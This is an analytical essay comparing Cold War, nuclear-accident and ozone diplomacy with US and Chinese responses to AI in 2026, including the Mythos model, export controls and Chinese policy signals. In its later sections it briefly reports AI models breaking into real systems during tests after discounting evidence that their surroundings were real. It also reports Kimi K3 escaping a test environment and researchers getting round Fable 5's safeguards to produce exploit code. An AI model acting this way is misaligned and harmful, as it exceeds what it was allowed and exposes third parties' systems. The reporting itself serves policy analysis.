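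The physicist Evgeny Velikhov went to Washington to discuss nuclear winter at a Senate forum. He later advised the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, on arms control as chair of a committee of scientists, which is the subject of *Gorbachev's unofficial arms control advisers* in Physics Today. In 1986 he stood with an American scientist at a Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan, a visit that would have been hard to imagine a few years earlier. This history is evidence that scientists' contacts across the Cold War divide could affect policy, but not that nuclear winter in particular frightened Gorbachev.

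In December 1987, four years after Able Archer, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles. Gorbachev had taken power in between, and his wish to reform the Soviet Union explains the treaty at least as well as the fears of 1983 do.

### Three Mile Island and Chernobyl

On 28 March 1979 a fault in the cooling system, made worse by operators' mistakes, caused a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left the area. The accident led to major reforms of American nuclear regulation, according to The Option Space, a newsletter on AI and geopolitics. France and the Netherlands sent observers, and regulators in many countries improved their emergency planning. Nobody negotiated a treaty, since the accident had harmed no other country and the United States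 could fix its own rules.

The Soviet Union had a large nuclear industry and good reason to study the American accident. One expert quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Moscow Rated Damaged Plant Among Safest* thought the Soviets had learned from it. He said that in 1980 they began building plants with containment structures, the heavy shells that keep radiation in if a reactor fails. The dates don't fit this explanation well. A large Soviet reactor with a containment structure started up at Novovoronezh in 1980, but its construction had begun in 1974, before the accident. The Chernobyl reactor that exploded in 1986 had no full containment, even though it started up in December 1983, more than four years after the accident.

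The Soviet Union hadn't adopted American improvements in training either. Before 1979, American operators had spent little time on simulators, but by 1986 almost every American plant had one. The Los Angeles Times' *Another Chernobyl 'Not Possible,' Soviets Assert* reports that Soviet officials admitted their operators had had little chance to practise on a simulator. Valery Legasov, the scientist who presented the Soviet findings, blamed complacency. Chernobyl had the best reliability record of the 15 units of its type.

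Some people in the Soviet bloc did become worried sooner. Karatnycky and Motyl, in *The Soviet Syndrome*, described dissidents who, after Three Mile Island, circulated papers asking the authorities to tell people living near nuclear plants about safety. But dissidents had no power over policy. Secrecy could also keep bad news from policymakers, and not only in communist countries. Tony Benn, a former British energy secretary, complained that he first learned of leaks at a British nuclear site from the news, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russia's 'Three Mile Island'?*.

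Chernobyl had very different effects. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and two days later workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout. Moscow admitted the accident only after Sweden pressed it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviets* reported that the first Soviet response was defensive. Radio Moscow called the damage "insignificant", and officials attacked the West's own safety record. But in late August, Soviet experts gave a detailed account at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, governments adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of an accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other arranges help in an emergency.

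The Option Space credits this speed partly to the IAEA, which already had technical experts, lawyers who could draft a treaty, and the Soviet Union as a member. The source of the fallout was also beyond dispute. But neither convention restricted how a country could build or run its reactors, and governments didn't adopt a treaty on reactor safety until 1994.

Gorbachev had political reasons to be open about the Chernobyl accident. The CIA's *The Chernobyl' Accident* describes how he used the early cover-up to argue for a freer press, and the disaster to remove officials left over from the Brezhnev era. A more secretive leader might have been just as alarmed but much less cooperative.

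Soviet officials took up the lessons of Three Mile Island only after Chernobyl. Fred Bernthal, an American regulator who had just led a delegation to the Soviet Union, said that the Soviets were going through "much the same thing" as the Americans had after the 1979 accident (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Seen Reassessing Nuclear Safety*). In 1987, 13 Soviet specialists toured American plants, including Three Mile Island. Their leader said that the Soviet Union had to bring its methods of estimating risk up to the American level (the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Experts Laud U.S. Nuclear Safety*).

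### The ozone hole and the payment to China

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were damaging the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. CFCs were common in refrigerators, air conditioners and spray cans. The United States had banned most CFC spray cans by 1978, although The Option Space claims that the chemical industry lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years after the proposal. A worldwide agreement took longer. In May 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and 28 months later, on 16 September 1987, governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, which required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century.

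Agreeing to restrict CFCs was a much more costly step than setting up a hotline, and alarm was only one reason for it. Shultz found the scientific evidence convincing and pressed for a strong treaty inside an administration that disliked regulation. DuPont, a leading producer of CFCs, had dropped its opposition because it expected to profit from substitutes. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) had been working toward a treaty for years.

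China did not sign the Montreal Protocol in 1987, although ozone loss was a global danger. At a conference in London in March 1989, China and India asked the industrialised countries to set up a fund to help them switch from CFCs to more expensive chemicals. They indicated that it would be difficult to sign without one, according to a news report republished by Sikh Heritage Education. Their objection concerned the cost, not whether the danger was real. Both countries expected to need many more refrigerators, while richer countries had already released most of the CFCs.

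The richer countries agreed to pay, and in June 1990 the parties adopted the London Amendment, which set up a Multilateral Fund and covered the transfer of technology to developing countries (ECOLEX, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*). Governments created the fund only after China and India had held out. The Option Space wrongly lists it among the features of the original treaty.

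The fund was a side payment, a benefit that one country gives another in return for joining an agreement. It began work on 1 January 1991, and thirteen more developing countries had joined the protocol by June 1991, according to UNEP's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. A British minister told Parliament that the same meeting welcomed China's announcement that it would join and increased the fund to $200 million (Hansard, 1991). China had stayed out for almost four years, then joined within a year of getting the fund it had asked for. It was one of the first 15 countries to ratify the London Amendment, according to Hansard's *Montreal Protocol*.

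Trade pressure may also have helped persuade China to join, because the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out and the London Amendment tightened those rules. China's leaders may have become more worried about ozone depletion as the science improved, but China didn't need a risk-awareness moment to join. It phased out CFCs by 2010 with support from the protocol's Multilateral Fund. Scientists later traced a rise in emissions of one banned CFC partly to eastern China, so monitoring was still needed despite the payments.

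### Comparing the cases

The table treats the two reactor accidents separately because they had such different effects. Times run from the event in the first column.

| Event | Who was alarmed first | When the other side was alarmed | What followed | Payment or trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962 | American and Soviet leaders together | During the same days | Hotline after 8 months, test ban after 9 | Secret trade of missiles in Turkey |
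| Able Archer, November 1983 | Soviet leaders, who had feared war since 1981 | Reagan recognised their fear within days | Conciliatory speech after 2 months, missile treaty after 4 years | None |
| Three Mile Island, March 1979 | American public and regulators | Soviet officials, after their own accident 7 years later | No treaty | None |
| Chernobyl, April 1986 | Soviet and European governments | Within days, as fallout crossed borders | Two conventions after 5 months | None |
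| Ozone hole, May 1985 | Western scientists and officials | No clear evidence of alarm among Chinese leaders | Protocol after 28 months, China joined after 6 years | Fund agreed a year before China joined |

Alarm was shared fastest when both sides were exposed to the same danger, and an accident in another country did much less. Soviet engineers could have learned from the well-publicised accident at Three Mile Island, but Soviet officials changed little until their own disaster at Chernobyl. This supports Guest's expectation that a visible event can worry two elites at once more than it supports the expectation that one elite will learn from the other's caution. It also suggests that where the harm occurs matters. If an AI accident hurt only Americans, Chinese officials might treat it as an American failure, as Soviet officials apparently did with Three Mile Island. An AI-driven attack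 that shut down banks in both countries would be more like Chernobyl, because both would be exposed to the danger.

The fears of 1983 fit this pattern less neatly. Reagan did learn from Soviet fear, but it was fear of the United States. For AI, the equivalent would be American leaders discovering that China feared an American attack or a permanent American lead. That might make them more willing to talk without making them any more worried about losing control of AI.

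Money took the place of alarm most clearly in the ozone case. China objected mainly to the cost of switching to substitutes, which richer countries could cover. It would be harder to compensate a government that thought it was giving up a military advantage, although the secret trade over Cuba shows that rivals sometimes find something to exchange. Most of the quick agreements also demanded little, such as a hotline or a duty to report accidents, neither of which would count as an extreme measure.

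These are only five events, and people remember them partly because agreements followed most of them. The 2011 Fukushima accident had the same severity rating as Chernobyl but led only to a non-binding action plan. Gorbachev's rise to power could explain much of what happened after both Able Archer and Chernobyl. Many Soviet records remain closed, and the evidence on China's ozone decision covers its delegates' requests but not its leaders' fears.

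COVID-19 fits least well with the idea that shared exposure leads to cooperation. It hit the United States and China within months of each other, yet the two governments argued over where the virus came from. The Option Space notes that countries took more than three years to negotiate a pandemic treaty, and that the United States is not part of it.

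## Whether the United States had such a moment in 2026

The AI event that most alarmed Washington in 2026 was Anthropic's announcement in April of a model it considered too dangerous to release to the public. The announcement harmed nobody, but by mid-June the administration, which had opposed AI regulation, was using export controls against two of the company's products. Whether this was a risk-awareness moment depends on what officials feared and how strictly one reads Guest's definition.

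### The alarm of April and May

As late as 20 March, the White House published a plan for AI legislation that, according to GZERO Media, aimed to give American companies largely free rein so they could outpace Chinese rivals. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was in a dispute with Anthropic and had labelled it a "supply chain risk".

On 7 April Anthropic announced Mythos. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious and previously unknown software flaws with almost no human guidance, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, a system known for its security, for 27 years. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making its model sound impressive, but the maintainers of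 both programs had already fixed these two flaws, which is good evidence that they were real.

Anthropic did not release Mythos to the public. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The aim was for them to find and fix flaws before anyone else had a comparable model.

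Officials already knew about Mythos because Anthropic had been discussing it with them. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met the heads of five of the largest American banks, whom they had summoned at short notice to make sure the banks were protecting their systems. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) revealed the meeting three days later and quoted the White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett as saying there was "definitely a sense of urgency". Some of Bloomberg's sources thought Powell's presence showed that the worry was about the whole financial system and was unrelated to the Pentagon's quarrel.

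Other senior officials soon got involved. On 17 April Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) suggests that the officials' motives were mixed. A Trump adviser complained of "all this drama" around the company, while the Treasury and other agencies wanted access to Mythos. Vice President JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit a year earlier that he was not there to talk about AI safety, held a call with the heads of the biggest AI companies. The Wall Street Journal's *How Anthropic’s Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos* reports that Vance was alarmed that models like Mythos could start cyberattacks on small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments were not equipped to handle.

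By early May the White House was considering an executive order that would give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Hassett suggested treating them "just like an FDA drug" (quoted in Just Security's analysis of the eventual order). Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that other officials wanted the government to see new models first but not to block them, and that the White House still saw beating China as an existential priority.

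This change had other causes besides Mythos. One source told Axios that a framework for testing models was in the works before Mythos appeared (*Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models*, 2026). David Sacks, who had championed deregulation as White House AI adviser, left that role in March. Wiles and Bessent then told associates that they would take a more active part in AI policy, according to Citizen Digital's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release*, which summarises a New York Times report. In Kingdon's terms, a proposal already existed and the politics had just become more favourable when Mythos supplied the problem. These other causes make it harder to say how much of the change was due to Mythos, but a risk-awareness moment can have several causes.

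The White House also became more interested in talking to China. According to Geopolitechs, a Treasury official told reporters on 24 April that AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi Jinping in May. Possible subjects for regular talks included AI models behaving unexpectedly, autonomous weapons, and attacks by non-state groups using openly available tools, according to The Decoder's *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI*. On 10 May a senior official said the White House wanted to set up "a channel of communication" on AI.

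This interest had clear limits. Aalok Mehta of the think tank CSIS said that week that "right now, there is almost no support from U.S. policymakers" for formal discussions with China on governing AI, because they saw AI as a winner-takes-all race (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*). The plan for a channel is compatible with this, because an emergency phone line needs much less support than joint rules. In Beijing on 14 May, Bessent said that the two delegations were discussing guardrails to keep the most powerful models from "non-state bad actors", but also that it was "of utmost importance" for the United States to keep its lead (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

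Trump then nearly stopped the domestic effort in late May, when he pulled the executive order hours before he was due to sign it. He feared it would slow American companies in their competition with China. The draft was already mild. According to Tech Policy Press, it described the scheme as voluntary and ruled out mandatory licensing, as did the final version.

### The measures of June

Trump signed the order on 2 June, less than two weeks after postponing it. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Developers can then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order also directs the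 Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies would coordinate finding software flaws and distributing fixes. It states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A few days later Trump issued a memorandum on AI in the military and intelligence agencies, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees both the memorandum and the earlier order as signs of "a more cautious, custodial stance". That description suits the order better than the memorandum, whose main purpose is to get the most advanced models to soldiers and analysts "without delay". The memorandum does require AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor and correct them. But the next sentence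 requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable or alter a system that the military depends on. After the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, officials may have worried about suppliers controlling AI systems at least as much as about losing control to the systems themselves.

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company by letter to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality right away, so it withdrew both models from everyone. A US official confirmed the letter to Bloomberg, whose article *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called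 the order unprecedented.

The letter did not describe the government's concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested the same tasks on other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argued that applying this standard to everyone would stop all new releases of frontier models.

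An interested party ran these tests on its own product. If the results are right, the government overreacted, but there could still have been a risk-awareness moment, because Guest's definition allows for mistaken fear.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, and promised the government earlier access to future models. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and both models were back the next day, after Fable 5 had been unavailable for 19 days.

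OpenAI also had to wait to release a model widely. At the government's request, it launched GPT-5.6 on 26 June for only a small group of partners, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a scheme is voluntary "in name only" when companies have seen what happened to Anthropic. The think tank often criticizes Trump, but the Foundation for American Innovation, a policy group on the right, reached the same conclusion. Its *What Should Be Done* (2026) had predicted that the June order would become a system of compulsory approval, and judged by 26 June that it had.

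### From July to December

In early August the administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework that the June order had called for, but declined to publish it. Companies may therefore know the conditions for releasing a model, but outsiders can't check whether those conditions address anything besides cyberattacks.

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. Nobody had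 asked for these break-ins, so they are closer to loss of control than anything Mythos did in April.

Congress showed more interest in binding rules than the president did. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals on frontier AI as of 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The draft SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill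 to outlaw superintelligent AI, but neither it nor the other three proposals has become law.

On 19 November Trump met Xi in Shenzhen and warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) presents these as contrasting approaches.

In early December The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' models had found weaknesses in the codes that protect digital communications. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards, but they announced no pause. The NSA's request concerned research itself, unlike the June measures, which concerned the release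 of finished models. But it was only a request, and a codebreaking agency has its own reasons for wanting such discoveries kept secret.

### How 2026 scores on the signs

Leaders' words are the weakest of the five signs in the US case. Vance named particular harms, but they were local and he named them on a private call. Trump, whose words matter most, spoke mainly about staying ahead of China. He pulled the May draft for fear of falling behind, and he gave a similar reason in November for opposing regulation.

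The evidence on money and staff is better. The White House chief of staff and the treasury secretary gave AI their personal attention, and the NSA took on the new job of judging frontier models. But the June order provided little new money, and directed the budget office to look for existing grant programmes with money to spare.

The Commerce Department's action comes close to the strong version of the third sign, which is that officials have a legal power to stop a release and have used it. The government used such a power within three days of the models' launch. However, the order was aimed at foreigners, and it affected Americans because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. It is unclear whether officials expected this. They also acted against products already on sale, and there is no sign that they tried to stop a training run.

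The clearest sign is the cost to American companies. The administration accepted a 19-day interruption for Anthropic and a delay of almost two weeks for OpenAI, even though it regarded the race with China as an existential priority. Hardly anyone in 2025 would have expected it to do either. It is harder to judge whether the measures were "very burdensome". Guest had in mind costs of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and Anthropic's statements don't include how much revenue it lost. The loss may well have been on that scale, since Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people".

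There is little evidence of the last sign, offers to rivals. The administration offered China talks but did not offer limits on American AI or inspections. Some members of Congress were wary even of talks. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat who has worked on AI legislation, told Semafor that he didn't see a path to cooperation, doubted that China could be trusted, and expected a channel to lead to theft of intellectual property.

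The evidence on costs is strong, and the evidence on binding rules is nearly as strong. Together they are enough to conclude that the United States had such a moment, if officials took the measures because they feared an extreme risk. Officials may instead have been retaliating against Anthropic, which the administration had been fighting in court. The Center for American Progress points to the administration's record of punishing opponents, but it also accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Retaliation also doesn't explain why officials restrained OpenAI, with which they had no comparable quarrel, or why the White House had been looking in late April for a way round the Pentagon's blacklist so that agencies could use Anthropic's new models. The feud may have made officials quicker to act against Anthropic, but it was probably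 not the main reason.

Officials also wanted to avoid the political fallout from a devastating cyberattack carried out with AI, according to Citizen Digital. This motive is compatible with real concern, since officials who expect voters to blame them for an attack must think an attack is fairly likely.

### What officials were afraid of

Nearly everything the administration did was about one kind of misuse, people using AI to attack computers. The classified test in the June order measures only cyber abilities. Bessent wanted to keep powerful models from terrorists and criminals, and the Commerce Department's letter was about foreigners getting around a model's safeguards.

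Some officials may have feared misuse on a very large scale. Powell's attendance suggests concern about the whole financial system. Senator Mark Warner told a congressional hearing that, according to the head of the NSA, Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*, which repeats the quotation, adds that this was a controlled exercise. Warner's statement is also a second-hand account of a classified matter, so it is weak evidence. Even if he understood correctly, a government would worry about a model that can enter secret networks mainly because a rival might use it.

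These fears fall somewhere between an ordinary problem and a global catastrophe. The failure of a small town's water plant is not an extreme risk, but the collapse of several major banks at once could be, especially if power and communications also failed. No official is on record as predicting such a collapse. The public evidence shows that officials feared serious national harm, but not how many of them feared anything worse.

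Loss of control came a distant second. It was on the list of possible subjects for talks with China, as "unexpected behavior in AI models", and the memorandum's language about controllable systems touches on it. But the incidents that best illustrate the danger became public only from 30 July, after the Commerce Department had imposed and lifted its controls and OpenAI had received its approval, so they can't explain those measures. Fear of loss of control was more visible in Congress, for example in the SAFE AI Act's provision to make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm other people.

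Fear of cyberattacks also made officials want defenders to have the best models. The June order gives trusted partners early access to frontier models so they can strengthen their defences, and Anthropic presented Mythos as a reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead". An official who accepted this reasoning would restrict who could use a powerful model but would have little reason to slow down the company building it.

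### Verdicts and dates

People can reach different verdicts on the same events because Guest's definition leaves room for several readings.

| What the reading requires | Verdict as of 5 December 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of AI-enabled cyberattack, and a measure that was unthinkable in 2025 | Yes | 12 June |
| The same fear, and a measure that was also very burdensome | Probably, depending on the cost to Anthropic and OpenAI | 12 June |
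| Fear of a global catastrophe from misuse | Possible, but public evidence is thin | Between 7 April and 12 June, if at all |
| Fear of loss of control strong enough for extreme measures | No | None yet |
| Enough concern to make an agreement like CHARTS possible | No | None yet |

A small group in the executive branch probably had a risk-awareness moment about AI-enabled cyberattacks. This judgment assumes that a simultaneous attack on banks and infrastructure counts as an extreme risk, and that at least some of the officials had such an attack in mind. Anyone who rejects either assumption should conclude that the United States took an extreme measure against a danger that was not extreme. Either way, Congress as a whole had not had such a moment by December.

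A risk-awareness moment begins when extreme measures become possible, and 12 June is the first date with firm evidence that they were. Some people would date the moment to 7 April, when Bessent and Powell met the bankers. The alarm started then, but in late May the president was still unwilling to sign a voluntary scheme. Officials had the power to impose export controls all along, so perhaps they could have acted in April if Anthropic had tried to release Mythos to everyone, but it didn't, so nobody can know.

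Six months from that date is 12 December, which is too soon to tell whether the concern has ended or lasted. The unpublished framework and the NSA's request suggest that officials were still worried about what AI could do to computer security, but Trump's position in Shenzhen suggests that their worry had not made him more willing to accept international limits.

When the year in Guest's forecast begins also depends on which reading is used. If the American moment came on 12 June 2026 and was about cyberattacks, a Chinese one would have to come by 12 June 2027 to fit the forecast. If only fear of losing control of AI counts, the year has not started, and nothing that happened in China in 2026 can confirm or refute the forecast.

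## What changed in China in the months after Mythos

Chinese officials spoke more anxiously about AI at the end of 2026 than at the start, but they had put few new limits on Chinese companies. Some of the change followed Mythos, and some had begun years earlier. To judge whether alarm spread from Washington, we need to know how worried people in Beijing were before 7 April.

### Concern before Mythos

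Scientists were the first to raise the risks. Yi Zeng told the UN Security Council in 2023 that AI posed a risk of human extinction in both the short and long term, according to MIRI. Andrew Yao called for attention to "existential risks" in June 2025. By January 2026 superintelligence was a respectable enough topic that the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, published Peng and Zeng's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a conversation with Zeng about it.

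Zheng Nanning, a former university president, had more direct access to the leadership, having briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. That July he told the World AI Conference in Shanghai, China's main AI event, that an AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". According to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*, he had not previously spoken publicly about frontier AI safety. It is unclear whether he had told the Politburo the same thing.

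Official guidance also addressed loss of control. In September 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China oversaw the release of a safety framework that included the possibility of future AI obtaining resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. A second version in September 2025 added a sudden "leap" in intelligence to this scenario and made preventing loss of control a principle, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory quoted in China Daily, said the new version was meant to protect national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025), Sheehan and Singer saw growing official concern about both loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

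The institutions behind these statements were weaker. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) called the arrival of CnAISDA, the Chinese safety institute, a pivotal moment for the country's governance of frontier AI. But AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* describes it as mainly representing China in discussions abroad, and not yet set up to do much research or testing of its own. The law also changed little. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a revision of the Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but added no legal requirements.

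At a Politburo study session in January 2026, Xi Jinping had also warned about losing control, although he was discussing future technologies in general. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies reports this in her contribution to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*.

### From April to July 2026

Anthropic does not officially offer its models in China, but many Chinese programmers use them anyway, and they took the news about Mythos seriously. ChinaTalk's *Claude Mythos* collected reactions from the first days and found few people who openly doubted Anthropic's account of the model. A security researcher using the pseudonym Wen'an told a technology outlet that, if it was all true, half the people in internet security should jump into a river. Wen'an admitted to exaggerating, but explained that a serious attack used to take experts months and that soon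 almost anyone might be able to start one.

Founder Park, an outlet for entrepreneurs, worried instead that Anthropic might collect "protection money" from companies whose values it approved of. It also expected that once the leading laboratories stopped selling their best models, weaker laboratories would be unable to study or imitate those models and would fall further behind.

According to China-based analysts at the consulting firm IDC, Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos as a precaution weakened China's national security. Chinese banks, hospitals and energy companies run much of the same open-source software in which Mythos had found flaws. Chinese companies were not part of Project Glasswing, so they would have to search for the flaws on their own, which left their systems exposed for longer.

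In May the cyberspace regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with less supervision than a chatbot. Developers must get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from an agent's improper behaviour. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a risk, but next to data poisoning and software vulnerabilities, so the agencies were probably thinking more about agents misbehaving in office work than about a threat to humanity. A 90-page report on agents from TC260, China's main cybersecurity standards committee, also concentrates on near-term problems such as data leaks, though Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* finds some concern about human control in the report's recommendations. Agents were spreading quickly in China that spring, which would have given regulators a reason to act even without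 Mythos.

Not all party intellectuals were alarmed. In June a party journal ran three essays about AI under the title *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("As AI Grows Stronger, What Do We Need More?") (Hongqi Wengao, 2026). In the first, Yang Jianlei wrote that people panic about machines replacing them because they don't understand how the technology works. He called AI a new kind of production tool without consciousness or values of its own. He listed China's shortage of advanced training chips as a weakness and did not call for slower development.

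Xi went much further on 17 July, in his first appearance in person at the World AI Conference. With AI advancing so fast, he said, countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". He called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control. According to Arcesati, the speech was his first known reference to losing control of AI specifically. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group writes that Xi had also given AI safety more attention than usual at a national science conference a few days earlier. In the past, Lu writes, leaders had left safety until the end of a speech or mentioned it in a list of other topics.

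Xi's second "view" on AI in the speech was that countries should "strengthen risk awareness", which is almost the same as Guest's term. The phrase is standard official language, so we can't infer much from it about how frightened Xi was. China's ambassador to the UN had asked for more "risk awareness" about AI three years earlier, and *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster 2026) traces the wider idea to a 2014 statement by Xi that development and security depend on each other.

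In the same speech Xi encouraged companies to keep releasing open models, which anyone with enough computing power can download, modify and run. The day before, the Beijing company Moonshot had released Kimi K3. Within a day the model overtook Anthropic's Fable 5 on a popular coding leaderboard, a first for a Chinese model, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026). Support for open models is hard to reconcile with a strong fear of misuse, because nobody can take back a model once it is published.

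### From August to November 2026

In August, according to The Straits Times, Kimi K3 got past the limits of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute. The same month Sun Xiaobo, the foreign ministry official responsible for AI, told a UN meeting that China was speeding up research into a broader AI law.

Official warnings became more frequent in September. On 10 September Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged risks from loss of control and from the use of AI in biology. Later that month TC260 released its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. The News International's *Does China agree with US AI safety fears?* (2026) contrasted the new framework with Beijing's rejection of an American proposal to slow down. The framework's date is weak evidence that Mythos prompted it, because the first two versions had also come out in September and a third was due anyway.

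The clearest evidence that Mythos itself worried a senior official is an essay of 13 September by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. He wrote that advanced American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could seriously endanger China's critical information infrastructure, and called for stronger AI security. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that Chen listed six main risks from AI, including one to the security of the political regime. His ministry is responsible for intelligence and counterintelligence, so it is his job to look for foreign threats, and greater threats give the ministry more to do. The essay is still evidence of concern among the policy elite, because Chen named the model and the harm he feared from it.

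Then, on 16 October, the commerce and science ministries proposed new controls on the export of 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Two of the AI items closely match what had alarmed people about Mythos. The draft would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and it would require a licence to export technology that uses AI to find software vulnerabilities. It would also restrict the export of a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of three conditions:

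- its training took at least 10²⁶ operations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

These details come from *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) by the journalist Rong Zhihui, who presents the controls mainly as a defence of China's "technological sovereignty" and traces them to the case of Manus. The company built a successful AI agent in China, moved to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators blocked the sale in April 2026. In Rong's account, the government feared losing valuable technology to an American buyer.

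The exemptions support Rong's reading. Foreigners could still use restricted Chinese models through apps and programming interfaces, and technology already made public would be exempt. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, an explanation from an account linked to the state broadcaster, adds that companies releasing technology as open source would get a nearly automatic licence. A company might therefore need permission to install a powerful closed model on one foreign customer's computers, but could publish an equally powerful model worldwide with almost no review. A government that mainly feared misuse would be stricter about publishing models than about selling them to a known customer.

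The registration requirement still gives Beijing advance notice of releases and a procedure it could later tighten. Companies had to start registering exports before the final rules took effect. Thorbecke's opinion column in The Straits Times, *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), interprets the draft as a signal that Beijing can stop the flow of open models, although it has not done so. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both completed registration by 22 October and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licences.

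The strongest warning came on 16 November, when *Qiushi*, the party's main theory journal, said that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals contrary to human expectations and threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) summarizes Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for AI development to slow. Chinese companies were not slowing down. Zhipu, one of the country's leading AI laboratories, said it wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", the kind of system that Zheng Nanning had warned about in 2025.

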